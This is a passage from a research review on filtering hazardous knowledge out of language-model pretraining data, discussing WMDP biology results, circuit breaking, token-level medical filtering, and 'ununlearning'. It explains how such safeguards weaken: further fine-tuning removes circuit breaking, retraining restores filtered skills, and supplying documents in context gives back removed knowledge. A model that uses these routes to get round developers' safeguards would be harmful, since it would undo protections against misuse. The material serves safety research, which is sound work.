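Models can answer many of these questions correctly without having learned any biology. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models only the answer options, the models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. A filtered model could therefore still score well, which would make the filter look less effective than it was.

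They removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. If the models had chosen at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions.

In another version of the test, the model sees only the question, not the four possible answers. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts it for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make no sense without the options.

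| Filter for the first 500 billion tokens | Filter for the last 50 billion | Proxy knowledge, options shown | Proxy knowledge, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords (strong filter) | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords (weak filter) | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
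| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

All four filtered models scored about the same as random guessing when the options were hidden, but 9 to 12 points above it when the options were shown. With 868 questions, that margin is too large to be due to chance. The unfiltered model scored 18 points above random guessing with the options shown, so filtering removed only about a third to a half of its advantage in that condition.

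Some of what remained may be skill at guessing. A question stayed in the test if even one of the three models failed to guess it, so the test probably still has many questions whose options give away the answer. In another experiment that supports this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the papers on the subject to make their content false, then added the rewrites to the last stage of training. They expected the false information to reduce the models' knowledge further, but it often raised their scores. They suspect that the models became more familiar with the subject's style and vocabulary, which helped them pick plausible answers.

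Seeing too few multiple-choice questions doesn't seem to be why the filtered models scored low. Training on nearly 100,000 such questions about other subjects raised the scores of both the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by about two points.

Filtering had little effect on general knowledge. The last column of the table shows scores on MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. The strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. Scores for everyday physical reasoning and for choosing how a description continues also changed little. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the weakly filtered model scored 7 points higher than the unfiltered one. Removing biology papers is unlikely to have caused this difference, which may just be variation between training runs.

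O'Brien and colleagues tested ordinary biology knowledge separately with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, and the two-stage filter caused no notable loss. They left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap too much with the proxy test, so the models may well have lost some ordinary knowledge in those areas. For the weak filter, they replaced the documents removed from the last stage of training with ones the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. Many of these were presumably about harmless biology, which would have helped preserve the models' knowledge of it.

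The filtered models' lack of knowledge was fairly durable. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on the expert-marked papers, for a total of 305 million tokens, the models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. The researchers suspect that filtering works this well only for precise facts, which come from a small subset of documents. Other researchers had less success when they filtered out toxic language, which is a general style of writing and doesn't depend on particular facts.

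### The same questions with the abstract in the prompt

For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the expert-marked papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The answer had to be in the abstract, but the question couldn't refer to the paper, so that an expert could answer it from memory. They told Claude which letter the correct answer should have, so that it couldn't favor any letter, and asked it not to make the correct option the longest.

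Each model then answered the questions with and without the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues published the scores only as a chart, but EleutherAI's blog post about the study, *Deep Ignorance*, describes the results in words. The filtered model scored close to random guessing without the abstract. With it, the model did much better, scoring only slightly below the unfiltered model.

The low scores without the abstract suggest that the new questions were harder to guess than those in WMDP, where the filtered models still scored well above chance when they could see the options. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the abstracts.

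O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on material about a million times as long as an abstract, and the models still scored below the unfiltered model on WMDP. The comparison favors the abstract, though, because someone had already picked the one that answered the question, whereas training has to prepare a model for any question about the subject.

EleutherAI suggests that the unfiltered model kept a small lead because the best results come from combining stored knowledge with the context. A simple calculation shows how this could happen even if both models read equally well. Suppose a model finds the answer in the abstract with probability r. Otherwise, it gives the answer it would have given without the abstract, which is right with probability k. Its open-book score is then

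r + (1 − r) · k.

As an illustration, if both models find the answer in the abstract 80% of the time and otherwise do as well as they would without it, a filtered model that is right 25% of the time without the abstract would score 85% with it. An unfiltered model that is right 45% of the time without it would score 89%. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 4, even though both models use the abstracts equally well. The unfiltered model's small lead is therefore weak evidence that missing background knowledge made the abstracts harder to understand.

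### Finding an answer and learning a skill

O'Brien and colleagues wanted the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, but they asked Claude for difficult, PhD-level questions that require deep understanding and solid background knowledge. They don't report giving the test to people, so it isn't certain which description fits better. But the filtered models did well despite lacking the specialist knowledge, which suggests that most of the questions were easy with the abstract.

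An invented abstract on a harmless subject shows how much the difficulty can vary:

*Larvae of the marsh beetle survived best at 16 °C. At 12 °C they ate too little to grow, and at 22 °C a gut fungus killed most of them. Adding a fungicide to the water eliminated the fungus without harming the larvae.*

| Question or task | What it requires |
|---|---|
| What kills most marsh beetle larvae at 22 °C? | Finding one phrase |
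| At which of the three temperatures would the fungicide help most? | Combining two sentences |
| A breeder's larvae are dying at 16 °C. What should she check first? | Knowledge of raising insects, most of which isn't in the abstract |
| Write a plan for raising 1,000 larvae | The full paper, background knowledge and many correct details |

When a question is trivial with the abstract, a model can look up the answer, as with the question about the gut fungus or the word for "fish" in the invented language Pelu. It doesn't need to know what a fungus is. With four options, it may not even need to understand the relevant sentence, because the correct option probably shares more words with the abstract than the others. Testing a program that picks the option with the most words in common would show how much this overlap helps. Aycock and colleagues ran a similar check for Kalamang with their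 word-by-word dictionary program, but O'Brien and colleagues don't report one.

The open-book result shows that the filter didn't damage the models' ability to read and use a passage. This isn't surprising, since models learn that skill from all kinds of text and the filter removed less than a tenth of the documents. The result doesn't show that a filtered model could learn from a manual how to do something it couldn't do before.

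Even so, these models were in a much better position than talkie was with Python, because they had learned ordinary biology in pretraining and had only a narrow gap in their knowledge. If a document on the missing subject relies mainly on ordinary biology, a filtered model may well be able to use it for more than looking up facts. The model may struggle as talkie did if the document relies on other material that the filter removed.

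To find out, researchers would need a harder test:

- The documents should be whole papers, textbook chapters or manuals. O'Brien and colleagues' models were trained on stretches of only 2,048 tokens, too short for most scientific papers, so this would probably require different models.
- The answers shouldn't be in any one place. The model should have to combine several passages or apply them to a new case, as in CL-bench.
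- The model should write its answer instead of choosing from four options, and an incomplete answer should get partial credit.
- Some of the supplied documents should be irrelevant or wrong. EleutherAI compares its own test to a search engine that always returns exactly the right text.
- An unfiltered model of the same design should get the same documents. It would also help to know how well people without training in the subject do with them.

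Researchers could filter out text about a harmless subject, such as raising insects, and learn just as much about how well documents in context replace what a model missed in pretraining.

The difficulty of the test matters because an easy one makes any filter look useless once the document is available. In the calculation above, the open-book gap between the two models is

(1 − r) × the closed-book gap.

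If the models could find only 30% of the answers in the documents, 14 of the 20 points would remain instead of 4. The gap could even grow if the filtered model were worse at using the documents. For example, if it could use them for 20% of the questions and the unfiltered model for 30%, the scores would be 40% and about 62%, a gap of nearly 22 points. The nanochat results show that this is possible, since the larger models gained many more points from a relevant passage than the smallest ones did.

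### How circuit breaking interferes with reading

Filtering can't stop a model from using a passage in its context, so O'Brien and colleagues combined it with circuit breaking, which can. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced this method in 2024. It trains the model further after pretraining so that its internal processing is disrupted whenever the text is about a forbidden subject.

Circuit breaking adds a small set of extra weights to some of the layers (six of the 32 in these models), which change the list of numbers that each layer produces for a token. Training aims to keep these lists the same for harmless text. It also aims to make each new list for text on the forbidden subject perpendicular to the old one, so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives zero.

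Suppose that before circuit breaking, a layer produces the list (3, 4) for a token in a forbidden document, and a later layer detects the document's subject by computing 3 × the first number + 4 × the second. The result is 9 + 16 = 25, a strong signal. If circuit breaking changes the list to (4, −3), the result is 12 − 12 = 0, and the later layer no longer detects the subject. The lists in these models have 4,096 numbers, but the principle is the same.

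This disruption depends on what the text is about. A fact from an abstract passes through the same layers as a fact stored in the weights, so circuit breaking can interfere with both. In the open-book test, filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues got similar results with a variant that adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal numbers during training to make the safeguard more robust.

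Unlike filtering, circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights and only disrupts its use. It quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same training didn't raise the filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge. This matters for open-weight models because many users retrain them for legitimate purposes and could remove the safeguard by accident.

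On the closed-book test, circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering when the model could see the answer options, and slightly less when it couldn't. Using both generally gave the best protection, although no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood every attack.

Circuit breaking had little effect on scores in tests of general ability, but these tests don't measure whether it would hinder legitimate users, such as a virologist who wants a summary of a new paper. A safeguard triggered by a text's subject can't easily distinguish her request from a malicious one.

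### Anthropic's filter for weapons-related text

In the same month, Anthropic published a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score how harmful each pretraining document was and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on the filtered text and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples.

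Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless ones. Claude was the best classifier on these documents but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model did almost as well. When they added Claude as a second stage after the small model, the combined filter did not reduce harmful knowledge and slightly raised the score. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. A classifier's results on artificial documents may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it will filter a real corpus.

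They chose the small classifier alone. At the threshold they highlight, it lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing would score 25%, Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of a third:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

The drop is well above each score's 0.4-point margin of error. Scores for general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly at this threshold.

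The model's advantage over guessing was small even without filtering, and Anthropic's filter removed a third of it. O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 42% to 46% of their model's advantage on all the WMDP biology questions, including the guessable ones. The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different models, corpora and questions. Anthropic's experiment suggests that a filter can be precise enough to preserve a model's knowledge of neighboring sciences, but it is weaker evidence that filtering can keep a model ignorant of the targeted subject.

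Chen and colleagues gave the models a few example questions but no text on the subject. They left open how much of the lost ability a user could restore through prompting or further training. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with short abstracts in context, but only models with 6.9 billion weights. They called for research on how filtering works at other sizes, a question that *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) took up.

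## How filtering of medical text works at different model sizes

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford trained a series of filtered models of different sizes for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to study the effect of size. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because the models they could afford to train were too small to show dangerous abilities even without filtering.

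The models have between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with about 20 tokens per weight, or 36 billion tokens for the largest. "Medicine" included symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and immunology. It excluded public health, epidemiology, psychiatry and pregnancy, so even a perfect filter would have left a good deal of text about health in the training data.

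### Filtering by document and by token

A document filter keeps or discards each page as a whole. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were about medicine. Most of the other pages also contained medical passages, and only about 23% of all pages had none. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and misses medical passages scattered across other pages.

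A model can learn a surprising amount from text scattered through its training data. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on English documents in 2019, and these contained French only in occasional phrases, such as a remark in the middle of an English sentence. With the right prompt, GPT-2 still showed some basic ability in French.

A token filter labels the words within each page. To get training examples for one, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal numbers into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labeled the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with neighboring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels, because running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much computation. The classifier uses the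 text on both sides of a word, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term.

Suppose a page on the history of exploration contains the sentence "The captain had scurvy, which results from a lack of vitamin C, so he sent two men ashore to find lemons." A token filter might mark everything from "scurvy" to "vitamin C". Rathi and Radford tried two ways of handling the marked words.

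| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, page kept | The whole sentence | The whole sentence |
| Document filtering, page discarded | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Everything except the marked words |
| Removal | The sentence with a placeholder for each marked token | Everything except the marked words |

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the true next token a low probability. Loss masking leaves the marked words in the text but excludes the model's predictions of them from the loss.

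Rathi and Radford compared the two levels of filtering in models with 521 million weights, removing 3% to 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less.

### Whether masking helps a model read medical text

A model trained with loss masking still has to predict "lemons", which is easier if it has learned something about what "scurvy" and "vitamin C" mean. Training therefore encourages it to learn the meanings of medical words, even though it never learns to write them. When the medical words are removed instead, the model sees only placeholders before "lemons". It has rarely seen a word like "catheter", so it might treat the word as a meaningless symbol when a user supplies a medical text. Rathi and Radford mention that masking may let a model develop useful internal representations of the words it doesn't predict.

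Other researchers also use masking to teach models to understand text without generating it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) left toxic text in the training documents but didn't train the models to predict it. The models got better at recognizing toxic content and didn't produce more of it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) masked a single invented marker word in training a model with 120 billion weights, so that the model would respond to the marker but not write it.

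*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) found that when some words in the training text were wrong, masking the loss on them repaired none of the damage to two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. This is plausibly because the wrong words were still in the models' input when they predicted later words.

Masking therefore probably leaves a model better able to use medical text in its context. Rathi and Radford don't test this, since they never give their models a medical document followed by questions about it. But two of their experiments are relevant.

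In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on medical articles until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model trained with medical text removed needed about four times as many tokens to reach that point as the model trained with it masked. This suggests that the masked model was better prepared to learn medicine, but the result may not apply to learning from a document in context, because fine-tuning changes the weights and reading a document doesn't.

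In the other experiment, they checked what kinds of text the models could tell apart internally. Models with 61 million weights trained with token filtering distinguished medical from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered model, but were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model that barely distinguishes one kind of medical text from another would presumably struggle with a medical manual.

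Recognizing medical text is enough for a model to learn to refuse health questions, though. Rathi and Radford trained the largest models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The removal model declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely declined other questions. The document-filtered model declined ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

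### Measuring the compute slowdown

To compare models of different sizes, Rathi and Radford measured their loss on medical articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. If a model gives the true next token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.7 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%. They averaged the loss over the articles' tokens, excluding those unrelated to medicine.

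For the unfiltered models, loss plotted against training compute gives a falling curve. To find a filtered model's compute slowdown, one finds the point on this curve with the same loss and divides the filtered model's compute by the compute at that point. At a slowdown of 7,000, a filtered model trained with 10²¹ operations predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with

10²¹ / 7,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

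For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both figures were lower for smaller models.

The figure of 7,000 is probably rough. By the same estimate as for talkie, the largest model took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations to train. A seven-thousandth of that is 5.7 × 10¹⁶, about an eighth of what the model with 61 million weights took. The matching point is therefore below the smallest model in the series, and the figure depends on extending the curve past its last point, unless Rathi and Radford also used the model with 13 million weights that appears in their list of designs.

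A growing slowdown doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less medicine. Their loss on medical articles also fell as they grew, though more slowly than the unfiltered models' loss. If the unfiltered loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the training compute, then

slowdown = (L_f / L_u)^(1/α),

where L_f and L_u are the losses of a filtered and an unfiltered model trained with the same compute. Take α = 0.1 as an illustration, so that the ratio is raised to the tenth power. A filtered model whose loss is 41% higher then has a slowdown of about 30, and one whose loss is 2.4 times as high has a slowdown of about 7,000. Fairly modest differences in loss become enormous differences in compute.

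With the same α, a hundredfold increase in compute reduces the unfiltered loss by 37%. If the filtered loss falls by 20% over the same range, the slowdown grows about elevenfold, even though the filtered model now predicts medical text better. The slowdown measures how far a filtered model lags behind an unfiltered one. Anyone worried about misuse also needs to know how much the filtered model can do, which may well increase with size.

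Average loss over whole articles reflects both the model's stored knowledge and what it learns from earlier text in the same article. If the first paragraph names a drug and explains what it does, the model can use this to predict the rest. Comparing loss near the beginning of articles with loss further on would help separate the two, since a filtered model that learns well from context should partly catch up with an unfiltered one later in the article.

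### Exam questions and health advice

Loss is a slightly unfair measure of masking because masking directly prevents a model from learning to write medical words, which would raise the loss even if the model knew some medicine. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on multiple-choice exams, after training them on 122,000 general questions in the same format.

The filtered models scored near chance on Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology and had no effect on other subjects. These exams are closed-book, so they measure what the models had stored, not how well they would learn from a manual.

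Rathi and Radford gave the exams only to the models with 1.8 billion weights, because the smaller models did too badly even without filtering. Their evidence that filtering becomes more effective with size therefore comes from the loss alone.

They also trained chat versions of the largest models and asked them health questions that people commonly search for. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. According to the main text, token filtering made correct answers ten times rarer and coherent and relevant answers four times rarer, but the chart's caption gives up to twenty times and three times. Document filtering did less harm, and none of the filters had much effect on answers to general requests.

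Some sample answers show how little the models had learned about medicine. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the masked model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the removal model described the disease as the formation of a larger cell. Only the document-filtered model connected it with contaminated food. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three models treated "cold" as meaning a low temperature.

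The models often repeated medical words from the question but almost always misused them. A document that explained the words might have helped, but Rathi and Radford didn't supply one.

### A second series of models

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. To use exam questions with small models, they measured the loss on the text of the correct answer rather than counting right answers, because this loss can change even when a model is still guessing. The table gives the increase in this loss compared with an unfiltered model of the same size, averaged over four sets of medical questions.

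| Weights | Document filtering | Token removal |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 |

The gap grew with size for token removal but stayed about the same for document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of the tokens at the largest size and 15% at the others, so some of the growth at the largest size is due to the stricter filter. The small rise from 2.39 to 2.61 is a fairer indication of the trend.

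Filtering can get more effective with scale as measured by the slowdown, even if the difference between filtered and unfiltered loss stays the same. In the formula above, again with α = 0.1, suppose the unfiltered loss falls from 4.0 to 2.5 as models grow and the filtered loss stays 0.5 higher. The slowdown then rises from about 3 to about 6.

Glarou and Jaggi also measured how much fine-tuning on PubMed articles a filtered model needed before it predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model. The largest model needed about 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token removal. A text of 100,000 tokens is about as long as the Kalamang grammar and would fit into the context window of many current models. However, part of the improvement probably comes from learning the distinctive style of PubMed articles.

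Glarou and Jaggi's paper is mainly about a way to make this relearning slower. During pretraining on document-filtered text, they regularly added a step that made the model assign lower probability to some of the discarded medical documents. Compared with document filtering alone, this tripled the fine-tuning needed at the smallest size and raised it about twentyfold at the largest, to 2.09 million tokens. Even two million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model, and Glarou and Jaggi caution that the trend may not hold for larger models or for hazardous subjects.

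### Imperfect labels

Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, they changed more labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million weights on data filtered with those labels. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when there were few to begin with, but further errors made less difference once there were many.

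A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text. This gets rid of nearly all the medical text and much of the rest. A large enough model can still learn other subjects from what remains, though it does somewhat worse on everything. Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering was about ten times less effective.

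Random errors may do less harm than a real classifier's errors, because they leave a few words on every topic, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss one topic and let the model learn it well. Larger models may also learn more from the text a filter misses. Gu and colleagues found that their larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in over 50 training documents as on those whose answers appeared in five or fewer. The smallest models showed no such difference, probably because they could hardly store facts.

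Rathi and Radford worry that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Filtering would then become more effective as models grow to a certain size, and less effective beyond it. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion weights, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of their comparison at that scale. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists how to scale filtering to larger models and corpora as an open problem.

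The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) is an alternative to filtering that depends less on accurate labels. It steers what a model learns about a forbidden subject into a designated set of weights, which a developer can then remove. In tests on artificial bilingual data and on biology articles from Wikipedia, it was better than filtering at balancing the removal of forbidden knowledge against the retention of other knowledge, but it required more compute.

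### Size and learning from supplied text

Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that large models could learn the missing skill from a few examples in the context, perhaps found with a search tool. Testing this would require filtered models of several sizes and a document on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues supplied such documents, but to models of only one size.

The closest experiment that compares model sizes is in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, which removed names from the training text rather than a subject such as medicine. These are the reading-comprehension scores for models trained on 2.5 billion tokens.

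| Weights | Anonymized, no passage | Anonymized, with passage | Ordinary, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.4% | 16.1% | 15.2% |
| 360 million | 0.9% | 22.0% | 20.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.8% | 59.8% | 55.9% |
| 3 billion | 1.9% | 53.9% | 50.5% |

The anonymized models' closed-book scores stayed below 2% at every size, while their open-book scores more than tripled. Larger models can therefore be much better at using a document even when they can answer almost none of the questions without it. The model with 3 billion weights did slightly worse than the one with 1.7 billion, possibly because its design is different.

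The closed-book scores make the models look more ignorant than they were, though. The researchers also replaced the names in the questions, so a question about where somebody was born didn't show who it was about. They also fine-tuned each model on the test's training questions. Most importantly, the models' pretraining data included plenty of text about births, elections and wars and lacked only the names. Missing names are much easier to fill in from a passage than a missing field like medicine.

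*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) measures the benefit of supplied text in compute, the same unit as the slowdown. On a general knowledge exam, adding search results from a collection of pretraining data to the prompt helped as much as training with about five times as much compute. The benefit eventually shrank as the models grew.

Documents might still make up for filtering, even though five is tiny compared with 7,000. The models in that study were unfiltered, and searching pretraining data mostly gives a model material it has already seen. A medical text would contain far more that was new to a filtered model, but the model's lack of medical knowledge would also make the text harder to understand.

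Testing Rathi and Radford's models could provide some evidence on which effect is stronger. The models were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, which is enough for a few pages on treating burns and some questions about them. Giving the pages and questions to the masked and removal models at each size would show whether masking helps a model use medical text, and whether larger filtered models learn more from the pages than smaller ones.

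## What learning from context implies for models trained without hazardous documents

A year before O'Brien and colleagues published their results on filtering, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that removing knowledge from a model can't control what the model does, because a user can supply the knowledge in the prompt. They were writing about unlearning methods, which remove knowledge after training and are a popular proposal for problems with privacy, copyright and safety (*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, 2025). The argument applies equally to a filtered model, which never had the knowledge.

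### Ununlearning

The strictest standard for unlearning comes from privacy. If someone asks a company to delete her data, exact unlearning produces a model that is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. A model that never trained on the data already meets this standard, so no unlearning method can do better than a perfect filter.

A developer who worries about weapons wants the model to be unable to produce certain content, which is a different goal. For this purpose, Shumailov and colleagues count everything a model can draw on as its knowledge, including the prompt and any documents it retrieves. They define ununlearning as a process in which in-context learning gives a model knowledge that a developer had removed or that the model never had. If M is the original model, M̂ is the model without the forbidden knowledge, and X̂ is the forbidden material, ununlearning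 has succeeded when

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂).

In other words, with the right prompt, the second model answers about as the first one would have.

To explain why this is hard to prevent, they divide knowledge into axioms, the smallest facts, and theorems, which combine them. In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger, the model still knows about cats, size and stripes, so a user can restore the concept by writing that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The developer could remove stripes too, but then the model would no longer understand zebras. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises a similar doubt about cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

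*UnUnlearning* reports no measurements, and its tiger example is convenient because one sentence supplies everything that is missing. Still, the distinction may help explain why O'Brien and colleagues' models, which had kept their ordinary biology knowledge, did well when given the right abstract, while talkie learned little from a few Python programs. A document seems to restore more when the model still has the background knowledge needed to understand it. A developer could make hazardous documents less useful by filtering out more of the surrounding science, but legitimate users would lose that science too.

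Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter content while a model is in use, by checking what users ask and what the model answers. They don't expect this to work perfectly either. Whether a request is harmful often depends on its context, and a malicious user can learn from a refusal which information is sensitive.

### The argument that filtering weakens with scale

The tiger argument holds for a model of any size, provided it can learn from its context. Combined with the evidence that larger models learn more from documents, it leads to a more worrying claim:

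1. A filtered model lacks certain hazardous knowledge.
2. A user can obtain documents that contain this knowledge.
3. Larger models learn more from documents in their context.
4. What a model learns from a document in this way is close to what training would have given it.
5. Filtering therefore protects less as models grow.

Closed-book tests in biology and medicine showed that filtered models lack much of the targeted knowledge, but a model can sometimes infer part of a missing subject from the rest of its corpus. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models on chess games in which no check ever occurs. (A check is an attack on the king, which the player has to answer at once.) Given the first check of other games, these models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games,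 compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

These models weren't fully competent, though. In a related experiment, a model saw checks in its training games but never learned to predict the replies. It put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. It had most of what it needed to answer a check well, but it hadn't learned that a check must be answered. A model in this position needs to be told very little, but chess has a few strict rules, and a model might infer much less about a missing part of biology.

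Many hazardous documents are probably easy to find, because developers take most pretraining text from the web, and filtering their copy leaves the originals online. Choosing the right documents is harder. O'Brien and colleagues mention that the datasets and tests for WMDP, the benchmark they used, cost more than $200,000 to make. They suspect that getting good data would be the main obstacle to retraining a filtered model. A prompt requires far fewer documents than retraining does, but the person writing it still has to know which ones are accurate and relevant.

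Among small models, such as those trained on anonymized text, there is good evidence that larger ones learn more from documents. Among large models, the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of better training. On CL-bench, GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1, and a newer Qwen model did better than some much larger ones. A safer claim is that better models learn more from documents, whatever makes them better. This is enough for the argument, since developers are both making models larger and training them better, but it makes the pace of improvement hard to predict.

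The claim that a document is nearly as good as training is the weakest of the four. The best evidence for it is the open-book biology test, where the filtered model came close to the unfiltered one, but most of those questions probably required only looking up an answer. Results on harder tasks count against the claim. The best model solved about a quarter of the CL-bench tasks, and fine-tuning taught models new programming languages better than examples in the prompt did. Models translating Kalamang also learned more from examples than from explanations, so a document that describes a method without worked examples may not help them much.

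CL-bench may make learning from documents look harder than it would be for a filtered subject. Marosi and Antal compared how quickly their chess models learned to answer checks with how quickly they learned a scrambled version of the same rule, in which a fixed table swapped each correct move for another. A model trained from scratch needed about the same amount of data for each. A model that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one, because only the real one fitted what it knew. CL-bench's fictional laws and invented mathematics are somewhat like the scrambled rule, whereas a real science that a developer has filtered out fits the rest of science. The comparison is only suggestive, because the chess models learned through further training, not from context.

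### Two gaps between filtered and unfiltered models

Filtering can become more effective on one test while becoming less effective on another. Both tests compare an unfiltered and a filtered model of the same size on the same questions about the filtered subject. The closed-book gap is the difference between their scores without a document, and the open-book gap is the difference when both have one.

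The table shows how the two gaps could change with size. All the numbers are invented. As in the earlier calculation for the biology abstracts, r is the probability that a model finds the answer in the document, and the open-book gap is (1 − r) times the closed-book gap.

| Model size | Unfiltered, no document | Filtered, no document | Closed-book gap | r on an easy test | Open-book gap, easy test | r on a hard test | Open-book gap, hard test |
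|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 35% | 25% | 10 | 20% | 8 | 20% | 8 |
| Medium | 50% | 25% | 25 | 80% | 5 | 30% | 17.5 |
| Large | 75% | 25% | 50 | 96% | 2 | 40% | 30 |

The closed-book gap grows from 10 to 50 points, so a developer who tests the models without documents will conclude that filtering works better on larger models. On the easy test, the open-book gap shrinks from 8 points to 2, so anyone with the document can get nearly as much from the filtered model as from the unfiltered one. On the hard test, both gaps widen. Because the closed-book gap grows fivefold, the open-book gap shrinks only if the share of questions the document doesn't help with falls from 80% to below 16%. The scaling argument therefore holds only if models get better at using documents faster than they accumulate knowledge in training.

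A widening open-book gap wouldn't make the filtered model safe either, because its open-book score in the hard test still rises from 40% to 55% as the model grows.

There is good evidence that the closed-book gap widens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford found that the compute slowdown grew with model size. Marosi and Antal found something similar in chess when they compared models that were equally good at predicting the rest of the game. They measured the odds that a model would answer a check with a legal move rather than one that left the king in check. They estimated that early in training, the odds for a model that had never learned to answer checks were about 13% of those for a fully trained model, and later about 1.4%.

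O'Brien and colleagues measured both gaps at only one model size. No published study seems to have measured both at several sizes, so nobody knows whether the open-book gap closes in larger models.

The closest evidence is about retraining. Marosi and Antal trained models with 7 billion weights on web text but kept them from learning to predict the names of countries' capitals until different points in training. Models that started learning the capitals late in training needed 11% to 22% of the data that a new model would have needed, and those that started at the last point tested needed 1% to 2%. In a similar test, a model trained without 97% of the text about Rust, a programming language, later closed half of its gap with an unfiltered model in predicting Rust terms. It did so with about 2% of the data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

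In these experiments, the missing skill fell further behind as the models improved, but restoring it took less and less data. The scaling argument is right if learning from context follows the same pattern, but these results come from retraining, so it may not.

### What a user with the documents gains from a model

Both gaps compare one model with another, but a person who already has the documents could also read them without a model. O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that a model with a search tool is likely to give such a person little additional help, because if the material is easy to search for, the person can search for it too.

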